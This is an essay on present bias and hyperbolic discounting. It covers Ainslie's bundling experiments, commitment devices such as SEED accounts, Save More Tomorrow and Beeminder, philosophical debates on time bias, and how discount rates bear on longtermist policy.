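A rule that someone fully expects to keep may take very little effort to follow. Ainslie (2021) points out in *Willpower with and without effort* that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath report little craving that day. He distinguishes this resolve from suppression, which is keeping one's attention off the temptation. Suppression is tiring and lasts only until the person reconsiders. Bratman has proposed that people keep resolutions by not reconsidering them, but Ainslie objects that some people do reconsider, fully aware of the temptation, and still refuse.

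A person who stakes more on a rule loses more by breaking it. Clinicians have described drinkers, smokers and dieters whose confidence suddenly collapses after a single lapse, and call this the abstinence violation effect. In one experiment that Ainslie cites, participants craved alcohol when they believed they had drunk some, whether or not they had. Someone who has failed repeatedly may also give up on a whole area of her life to protect her credibility elsewhere. For example, a student who loses her nerve a few times may conclude that she "can't talk in class" and stop trying.

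Rules can also become compulsive. A person who doesn't know how she will later judge a borderline choice has a reason to avoid choices that come close to breaking her rule. If she then starts to count those choices as lapses too, the rule becomes stricter, and she may give up pleasures that never threatened her original goal.

### Testing the bundle

In a 2001 study, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered student volunteers a choice between a smaller sum of money and a larger, later one, with the amounts set so that each student only just preferred the smaller sum. Some students then made this choice five times, several days apart. Others made all five choices at the start, and many more of them took the larger sums. The result was the same with slices of pizza.

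A third group chose freely each time but heard at the start that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. This is the closer test of Ainslie's theory, because nothing bound the students' later choices. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, point out that the suggestion had a significant effect for food but not for money. In a later experiment by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, the suggestion made smokers, but not non-smokers, more patient about money.

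*Building blocks of self-control* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) reports an experiment in which rats pressed once to choose a reward that came either once or three times in succession. When the rats were close to indifferent between a smaller, immediate amount of sugar water and a larger, delayed one, they chose the larger more often if the press determined three deliveries. The rats cannot have been following advice, so this result supports the claim that delayed rewards add up as the theory requires. It is not evidence that an animal treats one free choice as a prediction of the next.

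Stein and Madden addressed a problem in earlier human studies, where a bundle also contained more money in total. They asked 252 American adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, and kept those totals fixed while splitting them into one, three or nine payments. The average wait people would accept rose from 266 days with one payment to 443 with three and 715 with nine. In a study of 302 smokers, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect for losses than for gains, so bundling may help people give more weight to future illness.

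There is therefore good evidence that people become more patient when one choice settles many, but much weaker evidence that a free choice works as a precedent. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, reports positive results in three of four bundling experiments, and Ainslie concedes that the results "have not been dramatic". He blames short series and small rewards, which is plausible given how much a forecast has to change in a series of nine.

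Ainslie also uses bundling to argue against the beta-delta model. He imagines rewards of 10 arriving ten time units apart, with the first ten units away and discounted to 1. A hyperbolic discounter then values four such rewards at 2.15 and ten at 3.08, while an exponential discounter values four at 1.11 and ten at hardly any more. For the same reason, distant rewards add almost nothing for a beta-delta discounter.

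This depends on δ being very low. With β at one half and δ at 1, a person who bundles two of the 60-or-100 choices values the smaller rewards at 90 and the larger at 100, so she switches sooner than the hyperbolic discounter. Even with a lower δ, a long enough bundle will change her choice as long as she discounts by less than 25 per cent for each thirty days. Ainslie accepts that the model would work with shallow discounting, but he argues that people are born discounting steeply and become patient only by learning self-control, which is what needs explaining. That is a fair challenge to beta-delta as an account of how patience develops. The bundling experiments can't show which model is right, since both can predict their results.

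His other objection is that some people prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three, but not $50 in four years to $100 in six. The beta-delta model rules this out, since none of these rewards is immediate. But this evidence is again cross-sectional and doesn't show people changing their minds.

### Help from outside

People who rely on willpower often fail. *Willpower is overrated*, a commentary on Ainslie's 2021 article, cites research in which people resisted temptation in fewer than half of their attempts. An external commitment device doesn't depend on people's confidence in themselves, but they have to want it before the temptation arrives.

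In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to test demand for a commitment savings account. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients a SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits) account, which paid ordinary interest but locked the money away until the client reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group.

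Someone who trusts her future self has no reason to open an account that only restricts her, so the take-up suggests that a sizeable minority foresaw a problem. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to sign up, as we would expect if they were sophisticated about it. Some clients may instead have signed up to keep the money from relatives. The 72 per cent who declined could have been naive, free of present bias, or worried about needing the cash.

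Save More Tomorrow, a plan designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, lets employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, so they give up nothing today. Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 that at the first company to try it, 78 per cent of those offered the plan joined, and 80 per cent of these stayed in through the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay in forty months. They could leave at any time, so the plan relied largely on inertia to keep them saving, rather than on a locked account like SEED's. Employees chose whether to join instead of being assigned at random, so some participants might have saved more anyway.

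James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) give a less encouraging estimate in *Smaller than We Thought?*, which follows nine American workplace pension plans where employers enrolled people automatically or raised their contributions by default. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 per cent of income, and automatic increases added 0.3 per cent. Many workers left their jobs and withdrew the money, and only 40 per cent of those with a default increase accepted the first one. The study doesn't contradict the results for Save More Tomorrow, whose members had actively signed up, but it shows how misleading it can be to judge such a scheme by the contributions of people still in it.

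### Akrasia on LessWrong and Beeminder

*Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a 2009 post on the reasoning and decision-making forum LessWrong, brought Ainslie's theory to a new audience. It compares foreseeing a preference reversal to knowing that one will be forced to take a pill that creates a desire to murder. A person who knew this would try to restrain his future self, much as an alcoholic might move to a town that sells no alcohol. The post recommends Ainslie's account of resolutions and bright lines, but warns that willpower has dangers.

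One reader objected that akrasia means acting against one's better judgment, so a person who wholeheartedly favours the present is imprudent but not akratic. Another blamed procrastination on the unpleasant feeling of having an unfinished task, and advised getting rid of the feeling instead of fighting a future self. That explanation doesn't depend on a discount curve. A follow-up post in June 2009, *Applied Picoeconomics*, discussed using the theory in daily life, though one person's report on his own resolutions is weak evidence.

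*How to Beat Procrastination*, posted by Luke Muehlhauser in 2011, popularised an equation from the psychologist Piers Steel:

Motivation = (Expectancy × Value)/(Impulsiveness × Delay)

Expectancy is how likely a person thinks she is to succeed, and value is how rewarding she finds the task and its result. Based on the terms in the formula, the post advises people to make success more likely, make the task more enjoyable, and remove distractions. Steel based his account on a 2007 review of several hundred correlations, in which impulsive people procrastinated more. These correlations are better evidence that the factors matter than that they combine by multiplication and division.

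The equation is close to Mazur's hyperbola, with impulsiveness in place of k, but it lacks the 1 in the denominator. Without the 1, impulsiveness cancels out when the same person compares a reward of 60 with a reward of 100 that arrives thirty days later. The equation predicts that she will switch to the smaller reward forty-five days before it arrives, however impulsive she is. The popular version is therefore a poor way to predict when somebody will give in, though it is still a useful checklist.

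Beeminder, a website founded by Daniel Reeves and Bethany Soule, turns these ideas into a contract. A user sets a measurable goal, such as pages written, and the site plots her progress against a line that shows where she should be each day. If she ends up on the wrong side, she pays the money she pledged. The line makes each day a clear test case, and the payment gives today's lapse an immediate cost. She can make the goal easier or quit, but only with a week's notice, a delay Beeminder calls the akrasia horizon.

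A week is long enough only if her preference reverses less than a week before the earlier reward. In the beta-delta model, a week is always enough as long as "now" lasts no more than a few days. With hyperbolic discounting, it depends on the gap between the rewards. If she is choosing between 60 and a later 100, her preference reverses at most one and a half times that gap before the earlier reward, so a week is ample if the rewards are a day apart. If they are thirty days apart and k is 0.05, she will want to loosen the rule twenty-five days before the earlier reward, and a week will be too short to stop her.

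Beeminder's users choose to join and set their own goals, so their success doesn't show how much the site helps. The nearest good evidence is a trial of a similar contract by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), again in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract accepted, but the offer raised the share of smokers who passed by about 3 percentage points, and a surprise test at twelve months found a similar difference. The benefit may therefore be considerable for the minority who want such a contract.

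Even on LessWrong, some doubt the theory. *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?*, a post on the site, also raises the question. Doubt is reasonable, because people in some experiments rarely switched to the sooner reward as it approached. If hyperbolic discounting doesn't exist, that would weaken the site's favourite explanation of akrasia more than the case for Beeminder, since a daily target and a fine can help people who are merely forgetful or disorganised.

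An artificial agent able to rewrite its own code would have the most complete commitment device. Suppose it discounts hyperbolically, with k at 0.05, and will face the 60-or-100 choice in sixty days. It now prefers the 100 but predicts that it will later take the 60. By its present preferences, it should replace its discount function with one that keeps the rewards' relative values as they are today. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter gave the general condition in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011): at every later time, the agent's weights on the dates still ahead must be proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. The agent can meet this condition without becoming an exponential discounter if it keeps its hyperbola but always measures delays from the day of the rewrite, which ties its discount rates to calendar dates. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that an agent unable to change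 its discounting can still plan rationally by treating its later selves as other players in a game. The case for rewriting depends on the agent predicting its own reversals correctly, being able to make the change easily and reliably, and judging the change by its preferences that day. If it rewrote itself twenty days before the smaller reward instead of sixty, it would value the two rewards at 30 and 28.6 and commit itself to taking the 60.

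## Does present bias show that we undervalue the far future?

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, sometimes attribute the neglect of future generations to the same failings that make people put off going to the dentist. This explanation appeals to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If people can't wait a week for an extra pound, it seems natural that they do little for people who will live in the year 3000.

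This argument conflates three kinds of behaviour. A smoker who resolves to quit and then smokes again has reversed her own plan. A worker who saves little because she has never much minded how she will live at eighty cares less about her later self than her present one, but she hasn't reversed a plan. A government that buries waste where it will leak in 2400 is neglecting people not yet born. Each can happen without the others. For example, an exponential discounter can be impatient without ever reversing her plans, and someone who plans her own retirement with perfect patience may care nothing for people born after her death.

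### Paying twice to change one's mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, criticized preference reversals in a 2008 post against discount rates. In his example, a person pays a dollar in 2008 to make sure that she will get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010. By 2009 her preference has reversed, and she pays another dollar to get B instead. Yudkowsky concluded that any discount curve except the exponential forces people into conflict with their future selves.

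A commenter replied that selves with different goals need not fight, any more than different people do, since they can bargain or have third parties enforce a commitment. The commenter added that if the self of 2008 can foresee what her successor will do, she has no reason to spend the first dollar. The reply is right about the example, because only a naive agent pays twice. But a sophisticated agent, though she saves her money, still ends up with B, which she did not want in 2008, so foresight does not settle the conflict between her selves.

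Philosophers call a person who can be led into such trades exploitable. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024), asks why that should make her irrational. Refusing both trades would have been better by the standards of both selves, but she never controls both trades at once. People whose tastes change in ordinary ways are exploitable too. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday might pay to swap fruit and then pay to swap it back. In the better version of the argument that Podgorski suggests, anyone who discounts in a certain way is committed to endorsing the same attitude in her later selves, and it is a mistake to endorse a pattern that would have her pay for nothing. In this version, her mistake is in what she accepts now, so not every change of taste has to count as irrational.

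None of this applies to someone who discounts her future consistently, and most economists have no objection to her doing so. Bryan Caplan claims that all discounting of one's future well-being is irrational. Rizzo and Whitman reply in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* that both neoclassical and behavioural economists object only to inconsistent rates. Philosophers are more divided. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* reports general agreement that hyperbolic discounting is irrational, but much less agreement about near bias, the tendency to care more about what happens to oneself soon.

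### Caring less about one's later self

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person should care equally about every moment of her life, and should never prefer a smaller good to a greater one merely because it comes sooner. He thought this was the common view of rational self-interest. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, says Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong that the view is common, since most people have robust preferences that conflict with neutrality between moments. Such neutrality therefore needs an argument.

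In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He chooses agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit calls this attitude irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. He says the same of a man who cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later, so that he prefers three weeks of pain in thirteen months to two weeks of pain in eleven. In ordinary bias toward the near future, concern fades gradually, and Parfit allows that this is "perhaps defensible". By this standard, the beta-delta model describes a less defensible attitude than hyperbolic discounting does, because beta reduces the weight on everything after the present in a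 single step. A defender of that attitude could answer that the line between now and later is less arbitrary than a line at twelve months.

The obvious objection to near bias is that later pains hurt just as much. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) describes a character called Proximus, who knowingly postpones pains even though this makes them worse. He has a strong reply to egoists, who believe in pure self-interest. Other people's pains also hurt just as much, so if egoists may consider who feels a pain, he should be able to consider when it is felt. Most people already think timing matters in another way, since they would rather learn that they had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday than that they face one hour of it today. But Proximus's reply doesn't work against someone who is impartial between people as well as between times, as many longtermists are.

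Other defenders of near bias appeal to the ties between a person's present and later selves. She may share fewer memories, values and projects with herself at seventy than with herself next year. Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, compares these ties to friendship. Most of us think a parent may favour her own child over a stranger, and a person might likewise favour the selves she is closest to. Dorsey accepts temporal neutrality. But the usual argument for it is that later benefits compensate a person for present sacrifices, and he finds this circular because it assumes that later benefits count in full.

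Podgorski doubts that weaker ties to our future selves make future pain matter less. Suppose Jekyll needs an hour of painful surgery and must also take a pill that will remove his memories and change his character for a day. If he has the surgery during that day, it will take two hours instead of one. He is only weakly connected to the person he will be that day, yet it seems clear that he should choose the one-hour surgery. The ties also don't weaken steadily over time, since a student may pass through a phase and then return to her old opinions. At most, then, this defence permits some people to discount some parts of their future.

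Anyone who builds software to serve people's preferences has to decide which self it should favour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what someone values from where she eats. It considers many possible agents, naive and sophisticated, with different tastes, discount rates and amounts of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to make the observed choices. Someone who sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way is probably naive and likes the café somewhat better, while someone who takes a detour round the shop may be sophisticated. For a person who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour, the program put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.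 Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 per cent picked the café, which is too close to an even split to lend the program much support. The method also assumes that her real preference is the one she would have without discounting, which favours the distant self from the start. More data may not help. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that behaviour alone generally reveals too little about such agents' preferences to identify the best course of action for them.

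### From one lifetime to a thousand years

Near bias about one's own life can make a person more generous to others. Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, argues that if we care enough about strangers and discount our own future, a stranger's present suffering will necessarily matter more to us than our own comfort after some future date. Suppose someone gives a stranger a tenth of the weight she gives herself and discounts her own future exponentially at 5 per cent a year. That date is about 47 years away for her, so she should give away some of what she is saving for extreme old age. If she discounted hyperbolically, starting at the same rate, the date would be 180 years away. The argument therefore depends on how people discount over decades, as Sung acknowledges. According to the published version (2025), it holds whether or not the bias is rational. But it supports giving to people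 who are suffering now rather than to people who will live in a thousand years.

To see what each model implies about those people, compare the weights it gives to equal benefits at different delays:

| Delay | Present bias alone (β = 0.75, δ = 1) | Hyperbola (k = 0.05 per year) | Exponential (5 per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3/4 | 1/1.05 | 1/1.05 |
| 100 years | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/131 |
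| 1,000 years | 3/4 | 1/51 | about 1/10²¹ |

β reduces the value of benefits next year and benefits in the next millennium by the same factor, so it can explain a reluctance to pay now for any later benefit, but not a preference for one of those dates over the other. If β is 0.75 and there is no other discounting, a measure that costs 100 today has to bring benefits of more than 133, whether they arrive in ten years or in a thousand. But if the payments also start next year, β applies to both costs and benefits and cancels out. Present-biased voters should therefore be willing to approve a levy to protect the year 3000, as long as nobody has to pay it yet. If they reject it, they must have a reason other than present bias.

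Phelps and Pollak originally used beta to compare generations, but it applies equally to the second generation and the fortieth, so only delta distinguishes between them. Experiments with gift certificates and snacks don't measure this beta.

A hyperbola does give next year more weight than a year in the far future, but the difference is much smaller than under an exponential with the same first-year rate. This is true at rates other than 5 per cent too. Compound interest grows faster than simple interest, so a hyperbola that matches an exponential at some delay gives more weight to every longer delay. If each of the next thousand years contains the same amount of well-being, then at 5 per cent the hyperbola puts 54 per cent of its total weight on the years after the first century, and the exponential puts less than 1 per cent there.

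Some hyperbolic discounters give the far future very little weight. With k at 0.05 per day, as in the choice between 60 and 100, a benefit a century away has a weight of about 1/1,800. Exponential discounters, whose preferences never reverse, neglect the far future even more, so making people's preferences consistent could lead them to care less about it.

### The case against pure time preference

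Longtermists object mainly to pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Some economists called this a mental failing long before anyone measured present bias. Arthur Pigou attributed it to a defective "telescopic faculty" in 1920, and Frank Ramsey attributed it to weak imagination in 1928. But the longtermist argument is moral, so it would apply even if people discounted later lives calmly and consistently.

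In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argue that we shouldn't discount future benefits and harms merely because they come later. They imagine a person of twenty-one who learns that she must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of only 1 per cent a year, one death two thousand years ago would outweigh more than 400 million deaths today. Cowen and Parfit consider several other reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the likelihood that later people will be richer, and say that none of them justifies discounting for time itself. If a benefit is unlikely to arrive, we should discount it for being unlikely. Not all benefits become less certain with time, so a fixed yearly rate is a poor substitute for estimating the risk.

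Hilary Greaves's 2017 survey of discounting in public policy also separates the reasons for discounting goods from the reasons for discounting well-being. A common objection to a zero discount rate is that it would require each generation to save an enormous share of its income, because so many people will come later. Cowen and Parfit answer that if this is too much to ask, we should limit what a generation must give up rather than pretend that its successors matter less.

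Andreas Mogensen partially defends discounting by analogy with families. Most people accept that parents may favour their own children, and each later generation is more distantly related to the present one. A single family's ties are a poor basis for public policy, since most future people will descend from other families. But when humanity as a whole decides about something like climate change, the analogy works better, because every later generation descends from the present one.

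How much discounting partiality justifies depends on whether there is a lower limit to the weight we give distant people. We don't usually think that a stranger counts for nothing. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If weaker kinship never reduces a future person's weight below a hundredth of a living person's, then even at a thousand to one, future people together count for at least ten times as much as everyone alive today. A constant yearly discount rate reduces their weight toward zero, so kinship could justify one only if it faded without limit.

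### What a government's discount rate contains

Economists who advise governments usually start from a formula that goes back to Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which to discount future goods, ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The growth term, ηg, discounts goods for later people because they are expected to be richer, not because we care less about them. If they were going to be poorer than us, g would be negative and the growth term would increase the weight on what they receive.

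In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who wanted the rate to match returns in financial markets, set ρ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and growth at about 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. Climate damage of 100 a century from now counts as about 25 today at Stern's rate and less than 0.5 at Nordhaus's.

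Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates, and growth and η account for the rest. The dispute is therefore less about whether future generations matter than people often suggest. Stern's 0.1 per cent represents the risk that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits, rather than impatience, and implies a chance of nearly 10 per cent that humanity dies out within a century. A hyperbolic discount function with k at 0.05 per year also falls to a yearly rate of about 0.1 per cent, but only after a thousand years.

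Some official discount rates decline with the horizon. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a rate of 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years of a project, falling in steps to 1 per cent after three hundred. Such a schedule need not produce preference reversals, even though it resembles hyperbolic discounting. Officials who are unsure which constant rate is right will get an average rate that declines with the horizon, just as people do when they face an unknown yearly risk. They can keep their plans consistent by keeping the rate assigned to each calendar year as time passes.

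If they restart the schedule for each new decision, they will reverse their plans, as Rasmusen's father did. In 2003 they would discount the year from 2040 to 2041 at 3 per cent, and so plan to wait that year for a benefit 3.2 per cent larger. In 2040 they would discount the same year at 3.5 per cent and no longer think the wait worthwhile. The change is reasonable only if they have learned something since 2003, for example that growth has been faster than they expected.

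### Short-sighted politics

John and MacAskill come closest to blaming present bias when they explain why governments neglect the future. They report a broad consensus that political actors have a positive rate of pure time preference, though little agreement on its strength or shape. They also mention procrastination, and they count the lack of strong commitment devices as a separate problem, because voters won't pay for a long-term project if the next government can spend the money on something else. That resembles a preference reversal, but it can happen without present bias, because a new government may have different aims. Their other explanations have even less to do with discount curves. They include ignorance about the future, elections every few years, and loyalty to living friends, family and community members.

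"Longtermist Institutional Reform" proposes four reforms. One is to set up research institutes inside government, like the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies before Congress closed it in 1995. Another is a permanent assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise on behalf of future generations. Governments would also have to publish the long-term effects of proposed laws, without counting effects for less just because they come later. The most ambitious proposal is an upper house of parliament that represents only future people and can block legislation. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

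The evidence for these reforms is thin. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff called the Office's reports useful or very useful, but that doesn't show that the reports changed what Congress did for later generations. Hungary and Israel each created a powerful commissioner for future generations, and neither post lasted more than about five years. John and MacAskill take this as a reason to begin with bodies that only advise.

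The reforms are also poorly suited to correcting present bias. If impatience were the main problem, a pension decades away would be a weak incentive. The natural remedy would be to commit now to sacrifices that begin later, as workers do in Save More Tomorrow when they agree to save part of their future pay rises. John and MacAskill leave new commitment mechanisms to future research. Their main proposals make more sense if governments lack information about future people, or if nobody represents those people.

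This suggests a rival explanation, that people neglect future generations because they are strangers. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin found in 2006 that people would give up less money for someone else to have $75 when they felt less close to that person. The amount fell along Mazur's hyperbola, with social distance in place of delay. Time bias also has difficulty explaining why many people save for their own children but do little for strangers alive today.

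Surveys about saving future lives have produced conflicting results. Maureen Cropper and colleagues reported in 1994 that the typical American treated saving one life now as equal to saving about 45 in a hundred years. Both groups were strangers, so this suggests time bias. But Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that the result depends heavily on the question. Asked directly to compare a death next year with a death in a hundred years, most people called them equally bad. Answers to the earlier question may have reflected doubts about whether the later lives would be saved, or hopes that medicine would improve. If social distance is the larger cause, holding voters to their own earlier plans will do little for the people of 2400, because those plans probably didn't consider them.
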